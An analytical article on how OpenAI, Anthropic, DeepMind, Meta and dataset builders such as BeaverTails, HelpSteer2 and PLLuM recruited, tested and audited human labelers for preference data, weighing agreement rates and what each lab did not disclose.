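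The 2.8-point difference suggests that the reward models learned some habits peculiar to individual labelers, but that most of what they learned applied to the rest of the team. However, OpenAI had used the test to select the labelers in all five groups. If the test had favored people with a particular outlook, all five groups would have shared it, and the reward models would have predicted the left-out group well for that reason.

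### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI's account of the test is unusually specific about the criteria but omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the results. It does not give the number of candidates, so the pass rate is unknown, and the 40 people hired could have been chosen from 50 or from 1,000. It also leaves out their scores and how far OpenAI departed from its soft cut-offs.

Short tests are easier to pass by luck. A candidate who would agree with the researchers on 70% of comparisons in the long run has a 42% chance of reaching the 75% cut-off on a test of 20 independent comparisons, and a 16% chance on a test of 100. A candidate whose long-run rate is 80% passes the short test 80% of the time and the long one 91% of the time. If half the candidates are of each kind, about a third of those who pass the short test have a long-run rate below the cut-off, compared with about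 15% for the long test.

OpenAI also did not describe any continuing audit. It must have measured agreement between labelers on items that more than one of them labeled, but it did not disclose how many such items there were, how often it reviewed them or whether it calculated a rate for each person. The paper mentions no gold items or dismissals. In the 2020 project, by contrast, Stiennon and colleagues reported that they tracked each labeler's agreement with researchers and dismissed the weakest labelers. The InstructGPT team wrote that it worked closely with labelers in the same way, so similar checks may have continued without appearing in the paper.

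On the checklist that NeurIPS requires, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had included labelers' estimated hourly wages and the total amount it paid them. It pointed instead to a satisfaction survey of 19 labelers, 17 of whom agreed that their pay was fair. All 19 also agreed that the instructions made their task clear, although the training labelers had disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the comparisons that more than one of them labeled.

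## Why did Anthropic not select labelers by agreement?

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic, which trained an assistant on human judgments the same year, did not test its labelers this way. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), Anthropic read samples of labelers' conversations with the model and kept the people who wrote well. This was easier than checking their labels, and the company hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller one with stricter checks.

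Anthropic's labelers also had a freer task than OpenAI's. They chatted with a model about anything they liked, and at each turn they picked one of two answers to continue with. For the helpfulness data, Anthropic told them to ask the model for help and pick the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, it told them to provoke the model into bad behavior (red teaming) and pick the more harmful answer. It largely let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The project produced about 162,000 comparisons.

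### Choosing people by their writing

Anthropic recruited most of its labelers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. There, it invited only US-based workers with the platform's "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a strong record. Anthropic had also tried the platform's general and international workers. Their data looked considerably worse in spot-checks, but Anthropic did not study the difference systematically.

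About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read only those people's conversations, judging them mainly on sophistication and variety. The best joined a list of "select" workers whom Anthropic kept for the rest of the project. Anthropic banned a few people who supplied very poor data. It also hired through Upwork, with similarly light vetting. The select group grew to about 30, roughly half from each platform, and Anthropic discussed difficult cases with them on Slack.

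Upwork's hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful conversations, while Mechanical Turk's payment per task encouraged speed. Workers from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a given week. Payment per task could also lead workers to reuse a template. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report that some red teamers asked for an insulting term for one target after another, changing only the target and the first letter. Reading a few of their conversations would expose this quickly, but an agreement check might not, because two people can easily agree on which of two insults is worse.

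### Why agreement scores misled

Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They did not test this directly, but they tried some of the usual checks on labels and found that these worked badly for open-ended conversations.

In one trial, labelers reviewed each other's conversations, judging each pair of answers themselves and rating the conversation as a whole. Labelers who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the answers were harder to tell apart. For example, two equally skilled labelers might each match a reviewer 85% of the time in easy conversations and 65% of the time in hard ones. If four-fifths of the first labeler's conversations are easy and four-fifths of the second's are hard, the first scores 81% and the second 69%. With a 75% cut-off,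 Anthropic would dismiss the second labeler, whose conversations it probably wanted more.

Anthropic also kept replacing the model that labelers talked to, and better models made it harder to choose between responses. Its final reward model predicted 74% of labelers' choices in conversations with the original model, but only 67% in conversations with the last and best models. Labelers whose judgment had not changed could later have fallen below an agreement cut-off set at the start of the project.

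These are good reasons not to score people on conversations they chose themselves, but weaker reasons for having no test at all. Anthropic could have shown every candidate the same saved conversations, much as OpenAI did with its prompts, so nobody would have lost marks for choosing a hard topic. Such a test would still have missed one advantage of Anthropic's method, which is that labelers who ask the question themselves know what kind of help they wanted.

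One of the trials also casts some doubt on the conjecture about writing. The researchers considered judging labelers' writing by their performance as reviewers, but the review scores matched poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks of the conversations. Bai and colleagues treated this as a problem with the scores. It could also mean that writing well and judging well are different skills, in which case the spot-checks selected for the wrong skill.

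### What the 63% figure measures

Anthropic did check the labels afterward. Its researchers labeled about 320 comparisons from its test data and agreed with the original labelers about 63% of the time, a kappa of 0.26. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's results. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's 2020 summarization project was an estimated 73%, or a kappa of 0.46.

A sample of 320 has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Close calls don't easily explain it either, because Anthropic had already removed every comparison in which the labeler reported the weakest preference. But the sample may have been unusually hard. Anthropic's reward models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

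The paper's chart of these results also shows how often reward models agreed with the labelers and with the researchers. The models agreed more often with the labelers, whose choices they had been trained to predict. But the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did. If the labelers had differed from the researchers only because they shared a different standard, the model should have learned that standard and agreed with the researchers no more often than the labelers did. The small difference suggests that some of the labelers' disagreement with the researchers was random error, which averaged out in training as Anthropic had hoped. With so few comparisons, though, this difference could be due to chance.

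A small group supplied much of the data, as in OpenAI's WebGPT project, so their habits could carry over to the model. Ganguli and colleagues had 324 labelers in the red-teaming project, but roughly 50 produced about 80% of the conversations.

### Did the models need better labels?

The labels were good enough to train a useful assistant. Labelers preferred its answers to those of hired professional writers 56% of the time, although Bai and colleagues thought many of the writers' questions were too easy to test the assistant well. The training also improved the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model picked the better answer in 86% of a set of comparisons that the company had written earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group had reported an average human score of 75%.

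Anthropic never trained a model on filtered labels for comparison, so none of this shows whether a filter would have helped. Much of the evaluation also relied on the same pool of labelers whose preferences the model had been trained to satisfy. The pool also changed over time. Anthropic found that a mixture of early and later data trained a better model than an equal amount of early data alone. It credited the improved models that labelers were talking to, but thought that the labelers had probably improved too, which could explain part of the gain.

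Checking labelers' writing would not catch some of their mistakes. Anthropic's detailed instructions warned them that the model had no internet access and often made up web links, but they still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Someone who writes lively, varied conversations may never click on a link. A few gold items with dead links would have revealed the problem.

Other researchers have since found many flaws in the public version of the data, known as HH-RLHF. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked a filtered sample of 50 examples and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were factually wrong. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version without pairs that were empty, repetitive, toxic or too close to call. In one of the toxic pairs, the preferred answer told the user to "get a new mom". The data therefore contains bad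 answers, but labelers did not necessarily choose badly, since the rejected answers may have been worse.

More direct evidence comes from *RLTHF* (2025), which describes training a reward model on all the labels and then reversing the 25% that didn't match its predictions. A language model trained on the altered labels scored 55.7, compared with 51.0 for one trained on the originals. This suggests that the errors made the model worse and that some form of cleaning would have helped. However, this method can't correct a mistake that most labelers made. The experiment also changed labels regardless of who supplied them, so it doesn't show that Anthropic should have hired different people.

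Some of the errors may already have little effect on training. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) identifies 3,869 comparisons in which the label contradicts a consistent pattern in similar comparisons. A model trained on the dataset got better at predicting the other labels. It matched only 41% of the contradictory ones, fewer than it would have by guessing, because the similar comparisons had more influence on what it learned.

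### Labeling the same data again

A low agreement rate might be due to the labelers, the conversations or how the question is asked. To separate these causes, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The students had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions. Two students labeled each item in two ways, by comparing the two answers, with the option of preferring neither, and by rating each answer separately from 1 to 5.

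| Measure | Direct comparison | Choice implied by separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice | 59% | 54% |
| Same choice, or at least one student had no preference | 81% | 86% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Weighted kappa treats opposite choices as a larger disagreement than a choice against "no preference".

The students' 59% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 63%, because the students had a third option, "no preference", which they chose 20% of the time. Calculating from this and the two agreement rates, they agreed about 72% of the time when both picked an answer, close to the rates OpenAI reported for its labelers. The ambiguity of Anthropic's conversations therefore doesn't seem to limit agreement to 63%. The comparison is loose, because the students may have shared habits that Anthropic's researchers did not, and Dsouza and Kovatchev did not compare the students' choices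 with the original labels.

In the study, a student's direct comparison matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' comparisons matched each other. Rating and comparing also produced serious disagreement on mostly different items. The result of an agreement test therefore depends partly on the form of the question, and a candidate who narrowly fails one version might pass another.

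Discarding the roughly 13% of items with the most serious disagreement raised the kappa for direct comparisons from 0.40 to 0.64. Some increase was inevitable, since the researchers had removed the items people disagreed about most.

### DeepMind's narrower questions

Google's AI lab DeepMind took more care over both its labelers and the questions it asked them. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web. DeepMind asked labelers which answer they preferred. It also gave them one rule at a time from a list of 23, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked whether Sparrow had broken it.

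DeepMind recruited native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. These labelers first completed 5 to 10 practice tasks written by the researchers, and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each one. The researchers also wrote comprehension checks whose answers should have been clear to anyone who understood the task, and used data only from labelers who passed at least 75% of them. For the task of provoking Sparrow into breaking a rule, the checks were simple questions about the instructions.

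DeepMind's 75% pass mark is the same as OpenAI's cut-off for InstructGPT, but the two tests probably measure different things. DeepMind chose items with clear answers, so passing showed that a labeler understood the instructions, not that they would judge close cases well. Labelers who passed agreed on the best of three answers only 67% of the time, excluding ties, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44. Glaese and colleagues call this fairly low. They didn't report the rate for labelers who failed, so we can't tell how much the checks improved agreement.

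The Sparrow researchers tested whether narrower questions improved agreement. Two labelers judged each of 1,078 conversations against every harm rule and against a general rule not to say anything harmful. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The conversations were the same, so the wording of the question is the most likely reason for the difference. Anthropic had left "harmful" undefined. When it asked several people to rate its red teamers' success on a five-point scale, Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for groups, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

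However, specific rules limit what labelers look for. When DeepMind asked people to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of their conversations revealed problems that its rules did not cover. DeepMind also suspected that the people who compared Sparrow's answers sometimes preferred one without realizing it broke a rule, because many of them had not worked on the rule tasks.

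## What did Meta test and review for Llama 2?

In 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download, and gave an unusually specific account of how it chose its labelers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four entry tests for labelers and a review of their work by content managers. The tests had fixed pass marks, whereas OpenAI had used soft cut-offs. The labelers helped train Llama 2-Chat, the version built for conversation. They produced more than a million comparisons and far fewer demonstrations, but the review as described seems to cover only the demonstrations.

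### The four tests

Meta tested whether candidates could read and write well, understood its guidelines, and judged answers and sensitive topics as its own team did.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Completed three timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
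| Sensitive topics, ranking and writing | Answered 42 questions, including two written answers that Meta graded by hand | Agreement with Meta on 80% of the answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| Judging quality | Answered 31 questions, grading single answers and ranking several answers to the same prompt | Agreement with Meta on more than 26 questions |
| Writing answers | Wrote answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

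The third test required the most agreement. Labelers had to match at least 27 of 31 answers, or 87%, compared with the 75% that OpenAI used as a guide for InstructGPT. Meta based the answer key on answers from several members of its own team. It did not report how often those people agreed or how it handled disagreements.

OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons, so an 87% pass mark would be very hard to reach on ordinary close comparisons. Meta's questions were probably clearer than everyday work, perhaps because Meta kept only those on which its team agreed. If so, the test, like DeepMind's comprehension checks, measured whether candidates understood the criteria more than how they would judge harder pairs.

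In the fourth test, Meta's staff judged whether each answer was ready to use in training. If they gave whole marks out of 5, a candidate who got a 4 on all six answers would narrowly fail. Candidates could choose their prompts, so someone weak in science could avoid it. This may not have mattered much, because Meta's labelers also wrote many of their own prompts and could avoid the same subjects at work.

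Meta used the tests to select people for its "different data collection tasks", but it is unclear whether everyone had to pass all four. If they did, Meta's choice of who compared answers depended partly on each person's grammar and prose. Anthropic had also selected labelers by their writing, on the untested assumption that good writers are good judges, but Meta tested judgment separately.

### What the content managers checked

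After the labelers had done their work, content managers read it and approved what Meta would use. They were to approve an item only if it met four criteria:

- It was consistent with the conversation so far.
- It followed the instructions in the prompt.
- It had no mistakes in grammar, spelling or other aspects of writing.
- It did not encourage crime, dangerous behavior or abuse, or contain sexually explicit material.

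When an item needed only small changes, such as fixing the spelling or smoothing the structure, the reviewer made them and approved it. Reviewers rejected items that needed major changes and wrote feedback on how to improve them.

Factual accuracy is not one of the four criteria, although Meta had told labelers to write truthful answers. In one published demonstration, a labeler wrote a rhyming poem to help someone remember the first ten chemical elements. A reviewer could see from the text alone that each element had its own line and that the spelling was right. The labeler also wrote, correctly, that emeralds contain beryllium, but a reviewer who applied only the four criteria would have had no reason to look that up. Reviewers may well have rejected answers with factual errors they noticed, but Meta did not publish an instruction to look for them.

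Meta did not specify whether the content managers reviewed comparisons as well as demonstrations. The appendix mentions both at the start, then describes the review as a way to use only high-quality annotations in training. Read literally, this covers everything the labelers produced.

The details of the review procedure suggest that it didn't cover comparisons, in which a model writes both answers and the labeler only chooses between them. Correcting the grammar of the chosen answer wouldn't fix a bad choice, and it would change the text the labeler had judged. The criteria describe a good answer but don't cover whether the labeler picked the better of two.

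Reviewing every comparison would also have taken a lot of work. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, and the last batch contained 249,356. At one minute per comparison, reviewing that batch would have taken about 100 people a full-time week, and the conversations were so long that a minute would rarely have been enough. By contrast, ten people could have reviewed all of Meta's demonstrations in about six weeks, at five minutes each. The content managers may have checked a sample of the comparisons, or the prompts that labelers wrote for them, but Meta does not report that they did.

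### Why Meta stopped buying demonstrations

Meta started with millions of public examples of prompts and answers, but found many of them low in quality or too similar to one another. It replaced them with a few thousand better examples bought through data vendors, and the model improved notably. Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. Touvron and colleagues don't specify whether this total includes any that the content managers rejected.

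This result supports careful data collection in general, but it does not show what effect the entry tests or the review had, because Meta compared its own data with public datasets rather than with unscreened or unreviewed work from the same vendors.

Meta also found that data from different vendors and labeling platforms could lead to "markedly different" model performance, and concluded that developers need to check data even when they buy it from a vendor. This is useful because developers rarely link the source of their labels to the quality of the trained model. However, Meta gave no figures and did not name the vendors. The differences could have come from the labelers, their pay, the prompts or each vendor's own checks. It is also unclear whether Meta noticed the differences before or after it introduced its tests. If all the vendors' labelers had already passed the tests, the tests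 did not even out the quality of their work. Otherwise, the differences may have been why Meta introduced them.

Meta's researchers also closely examined 180 examples, comparing the labelers' answers with answers from a model trained on the demonstrations. To their surprise, the model's answers were often about as good, so they decided to devote more of the labeling effort to having labelers compare model answers.

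The check showed that more demonstrations might add little, but it did not show that the existing ones were accurate. A model can match its labelers because it learned well or because their answers were weak. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that even proficient labelers varied widely in how they wrote, and that the model also learned from the poorly written answers. Some weak demonstrations evidently passed both the tests and the review.

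Touvron and colleagues argue that people are probably more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them, and can recognize when an answer is better than any they could write. This is a plausible reason to prefer comparisons, but they published no agreement rate for the training comparisons to support it.

### How labelers compared answers

For each comparison, a labeler wrote a prompt and received two answers, usually from different versions of the model. The labeler had to choose one and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately. For safety, labelers tried to provoke a harmful answer, chose the safer of the two answers, and recorded whether each was safe.

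Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches. The first batch had 5,561, and the last four made up more than half of the total. Meta attributed the growth partly to labelers getting faster and partly to new labelers joining. It did not say whether the new labelers took the same tests as the first ones.

Under one published rule, Meta excluded from the safety comparisons every pair in which the labeler chose an answer they had marked unsafe over one they had marked safe. Of the remaining pairs, 18% had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, 47% had two safe answers, and 35% had two unsafe ones. The rule can't detect errors in the safety labels themselves, such as when a labeler mistakes dangerous instructions for safe ones and then chooses them.

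The ratings of how much better one answer was also affected training. Meta added a margin, m, to the usual formula for training a reward model:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )

Meta tested two versions of the margin, m. In the larger one, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss without a margin is 0.13, so training has little left to correct. With the margin of 3 for "significantly better", the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores further apart.

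Two labelers who always make the same choices can therefore affect the model differently if one uses "significantly better" more often. In OpenAI's 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues worked out how reliable each labeler was at each level of confidence. Meta reports no such check, although its third test may have covered related skills. The risk was probably modest, because the margin raised the reward model's accuracy on the helpfulness data only from 62.5% to 63%.

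The final helpfulness reward model predicted labelers' choices 80.7% of the time when labelers had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Touvron and colleagues report that people also agreed with each other more often on the clearer pairs. Meta must therefore have had several people judge some of the same pairs, but it did not publish the agreement rates.

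The same reward model predicted 72.0% of labelers' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but only 63.2% in Meta's. Meta's lower figure is more likely to reflect harder pairs than ineffective labeler tests, even though Anthropic hadn't selected its labelers by agreement. As Llama 2-Chat improved, labelers rated a sharply higher share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" and a smaller share "significantly better." Meta also asked labelers to move from simple prompts to more complex ones.

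### Agreement in the final evaluations

The agreement figures Meta did publish come from its evaluations of finished models, so they do not measure the training data. Meta does not say whether the evaluators had passed its four tests.

In the helpfulness evaluation, three people independently compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit when people choose nearby points on a scale. The score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was near the bottom of that range when two models were closely matched, as the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT were, and near the top when one was clearly better. In earlier trials, using five evaluators per pair instead of three had made no significant difference.

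For safety, three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Meta counted the answer as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Agreement among the raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 and averaged 0.92 on Llama 2-Chat's answers. Touvron and colleagues call this a high degree of agreement.

Evaluators could have reached the safety score of 0.92 while rarely agreeing on which answers were violations, because there were few violations. If two people each marked 4% of answers as violations at random, they would agree on 92.3% of answers, which gives a Gwet's AC1 of 0.92 but a Cohen's kappa of 0. Meta's evaluators were surely not guessing, and its measure may have used all five points of the scale, so its score is not directly comparable with the one in this example. Meta found lower agreement for models that produced more violations, such as Vicuna.

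Meta did not publish how often a second evaluator also marked an answer that the first had marked as a violation, which would be a more useful figure. Touvron and colleagues also warn that their safety standards probably favored Llama 2-Chat. When both answers to a factual question were correct, evaluators sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style.

### What Meta left out

Touvron and colleagues do not disclose how many people took the tests or how many passed, so we can't tell how selective the tests were. They also don't say how many labelers there were or how much work each one did. The only headcount they give, more than 350 people, is for the red teams that tried to provoke harmful answers, and it includes Meta employees.

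The Llama 2 paper also doesn't report what share of demonstrations content managers approved, edited or rejected. A high rejection rate would suggest that many labelers who passed the tests still wrote poor answers, while a low rate could mean that the tests worked or that the reviewers were lenient.

The largest omission is that Meta does not describe any continuing audit of the comparisons. It does not mention gold items, repeated items, regular checks against its own team's choices, or dismissing labelers. Meta worked closely with the labeling platforms, so it or the vendors may have done some of this.

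### Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta published less about labelers for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a process for collecting comparisons similar to Llama 2's, but doesn't describe the entry tests again or confirm that Meta still used them. In its model card for Llama 3, Meta reported that the fine-tuning data included more than 10 million human-annotated examples.

After choosing an answer, Meta's labelers could edit it themselves or tell the model what to fix. Some comparisons ranked three answers, with the edited one first, then the original choice, then the rejected one. Before training, Meta discarded comparisons in which the labeler rated the chosen answer only slightly or marginally better. This removes many close calls, where random mistakes are most likely, but it keeps confident mistakes. It also means that labelers who tend to give strong ratings contribute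 more of the final data.

Meta also analyzed data quality as the data arrived, used the findings to give labelers feedback, and made the prompts harder as the model improved. It hired linguists and native speakers for other languages but did not explain how it tested them. For very long documents, it relied mostly on text written by models, because reading them was too tedious and slow for people.

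Most of the answers used to fine-tune Llama 3 came from models, and models did much of the checking. A Llama model graded general answers in English for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and a reward model scored answers separately. Meta kept an answer if it got top marks from the Llama model or if its reward model score was in the top quarter. The two methods often disagreed, but Meta found that using both caught more of the good answers. Accuracy was now an explicit criterion, unlike in Llama 2's published review. But an inaccurate answer could still get through if the reward model, which was trained on labelers' comparisons, scored it highly.

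When Meta kept only coding answers with perfect marks for correctness and style, the model at first did worse on standard tests because the filter had removed too many of the difficult problems. Meta recovered the lost performance by revising answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed. A human reviewer who rejects every flawed demonstration could have the same effect, since labelers are most likely to make mistakes on hard prompts.

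Meta published no comparable account of the labelers for Llama 4, released in April 2025. Meta's model card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, says that the safety data combined work from unnamed vendors with text written by models, and that AI classifiers helped select good prompts and answers. According to Meta's release announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Llama models also identified easy examples in the data for imitation. Meta removed more than half of that data for the smaller models and 95% for Behemoth, the largest. This filter selected for difficulty and did not check whether a labeler's answer was right.

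The announcement thanks Scale AI, the vendor that OpenAI had used, among dozens of partners, but doesn't mention what Scale did. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI developers disclose, gave Meta no points for disclosing where its new human-made data came from, what instructions the workers received, or how it paid and protected them. Meta has also released Community Alignment, a separate set of human preferences. Outsiders can't tell from Meta's public documents on Llama 4 whether it still uses the four tests from 2023.

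## What do openly released preference datasets show about quality control?

OpenAI and Meta kept the labels for InstructGPT and Llama 2 private, so outsiders can't compare those labels with the procedures that produced them. Open datasets allow this comparison, but many come with little information about quality control. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that around half either reported no quality checks or described them unclearly. A few preference datasets come with much fuller descriptions of the process, from recruitment to the final labels.

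### How batch acceptance works

BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, contains judgments about answers to provocative questions, many of them requests for harmful help. Labelers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the vendor AIJet Data chose 70 full-time workers from a pool of about 200. All 70 had passed the College English Test and scored at least 90% on a test based on the researchers' own answers. OpenAI and Meta did not disclose how many candidates failed their tests.

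The researchers bought the labels in batches and could refuse a batch:

1. A labeler finished a batch, and AIJet's inspectors reviewed every item in it against the researchers' standards.
2. The researchers checked a sample of at least 10% of the inspected batch.
3. If they agreed with at least 90% of the labels in the sample, they accepted the whole batch. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before the team could reject it.

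Touvron and colleagues describe a different process for Llama 2, in which reviewers approved or rejected one item at a time. Judging whole batches takes much less reviewing, because the researchers working with AIJet read only a tenth of the work. It also puts pressure on the vendor. Those researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for face-to-face meetings.

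Checking only a sample can fail a good batch or pass a bad one. Suppose a batch has 1,000 items and the researchers check 100 at random. If they would agree with 95% of the whole batch, it passes 99% of the time. If they would agree with exactly 90%, it passes only 58% of the time, and at 85% it still passes 9% of the time. Larger samples make both mistakes rarer.

An overall agreement rate can also hide a consistent error. If 5% of a batch concerns drugs, a labeler could get every one of those items wrong, match the researchers on 95% of the rest, and still pass with just over 90% agreement. Such mistakes would not average out in training. Measuring agreement separately for each kind of harm would expose the problem if the sample included enough items of each kind.

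Other projects use similar samples mainly to teach labelers. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, project leads rechecked a random 15% of completed items and sent labelers corrections with short explanations. Between batches, labelers had at least one full workday to correct their own labels, and they were not supposed to look at anyone else's.

### Why did agreement rise?

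Over two months, the BeaverTails researchers' agreement with inspected batches rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Clearer instructions, more skillful labelers, or labelers learning to anticipate the inspectors could each have caused this rise.

There is good evidence that the instructions mattered. At first, labelers judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, using simple criteria for harm. They and the researchers disagreed about whether a harmless answer had to be correct, and about how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers then split the work into two stages, with labelers checking each answer against 14 categories of harm before ranking the answers. Ji and colleagues credit this change with raising agreement by about 15%. If they mean percentage points, the change explains more than half of the overall rise.

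However, part of that gain could come from chance agreement on yes-or-no questions. Two people who each marked one of the 14 categories at random for every answer would still agree on 87% of the individual questions, because both would leave most categories unmarked. Ji and colleagues do not say whether they measured agreement on each category or only on the final verdict of safe or unsafe.

The labelers probably improved too, since they had two months of practice and AIJet passed their questions to the researchers almost daily. But the researchers saw only batches that AIJet's staff had already inspected, so better inspection could also have raised the rate.

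Labelers may also have learned what the inspectors would accept, whether or not it was right. The BeaverTails guidelines list "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" under violence and incitement, alongside arson and rape. They also tell labelers to mark a false account of the events of January 6, 2021, as safe, because the error does not involve safety, law or morality. Many careful people would disagree with at least one of these rulings, but a labeler had to follow both to pass inspection. Ji and colleagues saw this danger and did not require 100% agreement, partly because doing so might introduce more of the research team's own biases.

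A developer could separate these explanations by keeping a set of items that inspectors never discuss with labelers. If better instructions caused the rise, new recruits would do well on these items immediately. If practice caused it, experienced labelers would do better than new ones. If labelers were copying the inspectors' habits, they would agree more with the inspectors but no more with qualified judges from outside the project.

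One measure in BeaverTails, agreement between labelers, doesn't depend on the inspectors. In the dataset's larger version, several labelers usually judged the same item, and they agreed on 82% of safety labels but only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons.

The 82% agreement is consistent with the batch figures. Two people who each match the researchers 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). By the same calculation, 62% agreement implies that each person matches a common standard only about 75% of the time. The 88–92% range therefore probably describes the safety labels, and the comparisons used to train a reward model were much less consistent.

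The guidelines required labelers to ignore safety and correctness when ranking helpfulness, and to prefer the more persuasive, specific and credible of two similarly helpful answers. Agreement on helpfulness therefore would not have shown that the answers were true.

### Filtering out disagreement

For its HelpSteer2 dataset, released in 2024, NVIDIA had several labelers rate each answer and discarded many of the ratings. *HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes hiring about 1,000 labelers in the United States through Scale AI. The labelers scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which made the scores easier to compare.

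Each answer went to three labelers. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it, and NVIDIA kept the three sets of scores that were closest together. Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation and ran automated checks. It also removed the work of labelers who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered untrustworthy. NVIDIA then dropped prompts where the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the samples. In all, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations they had collected.

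Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa at three points in this process:

| Quality | First annotations | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Part of the increase in agreement reflects clearer instructions from NVIDIA and Scale AI on difficult cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But keeping only the closest scores raises agreement even if nobody's judgment improves. If five people labeled an answer good or bad by flipping a coin, at least three would always give the same label, so keeping the closest three would produce perfect agreement. HelpSteer2's five-point scale weakens this effect but does not remove it. The published figures combine the effects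 of the new instructions, the removal of labelers and the choice of scores, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

This filter can also remove the better judgments. For example, two labelers might look up a claim in an answer, find it false, and score the answer 0 and 1 for helpfulness, while three others don't check and give it 3, 3 and 4. The filter would keep the three high scores, raising the answer's average from 2.2 to 3.3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can come from subjective preferences as well as misunderstanding. They chose the 2-point limit to balance noise against the amount of data they kept.

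A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs of answers scored 88.8% on the RewardBench test. The same base model scored 66.1% when NVIDIA trained it on the original HelpSteer, which had one labeler per answer, and 73.9% with Anthropic's much larger dataset. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks, because HelpSteer2 also had answers from stronger models and a different mix of prompts.

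NVIDIA also avoided some errors by removing non-English prompts and prompts containing code, which its labelers weren't qualified to assess. For the successor dataset, HelpSteer3 (2025), it included both kinds of prompts and recruited separate pools of specialists for science, coding and non-English languages. Commercial vendors now run similar programs on a larger scale.

### Testing people on the job itself

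*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a recruitment task that gave candidates a sample of the actual work. Candidates scored model answers for accuracy, safety, fairness and language, corrected flawed answers, wrote better ones where necessary, and explained their low scores and corrections. From 70 applications, the team chose people whose scores were consistent with the reference scores, who gave clear reasons, and who knew the subject matter.

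A written reason helps because two candidates can give an answer the same low score for different reasons. If a test records only scores, a candidate who found a false date gets the same mark as one who disliked the tone.

These recruits joined internal staff, who made up about 40% of the labelers. Everyone then labeled 100 gold items, received individual feedback, and could start only if their labels matched the experts' often enough. Senior reviewers checked samples from every batch for extreme scores, too many ties, inconsistent use of the criteria, and signs of fatigue. Only specially trained staff at one of the partner institutes saw prompts on toxic or controversial subjects.

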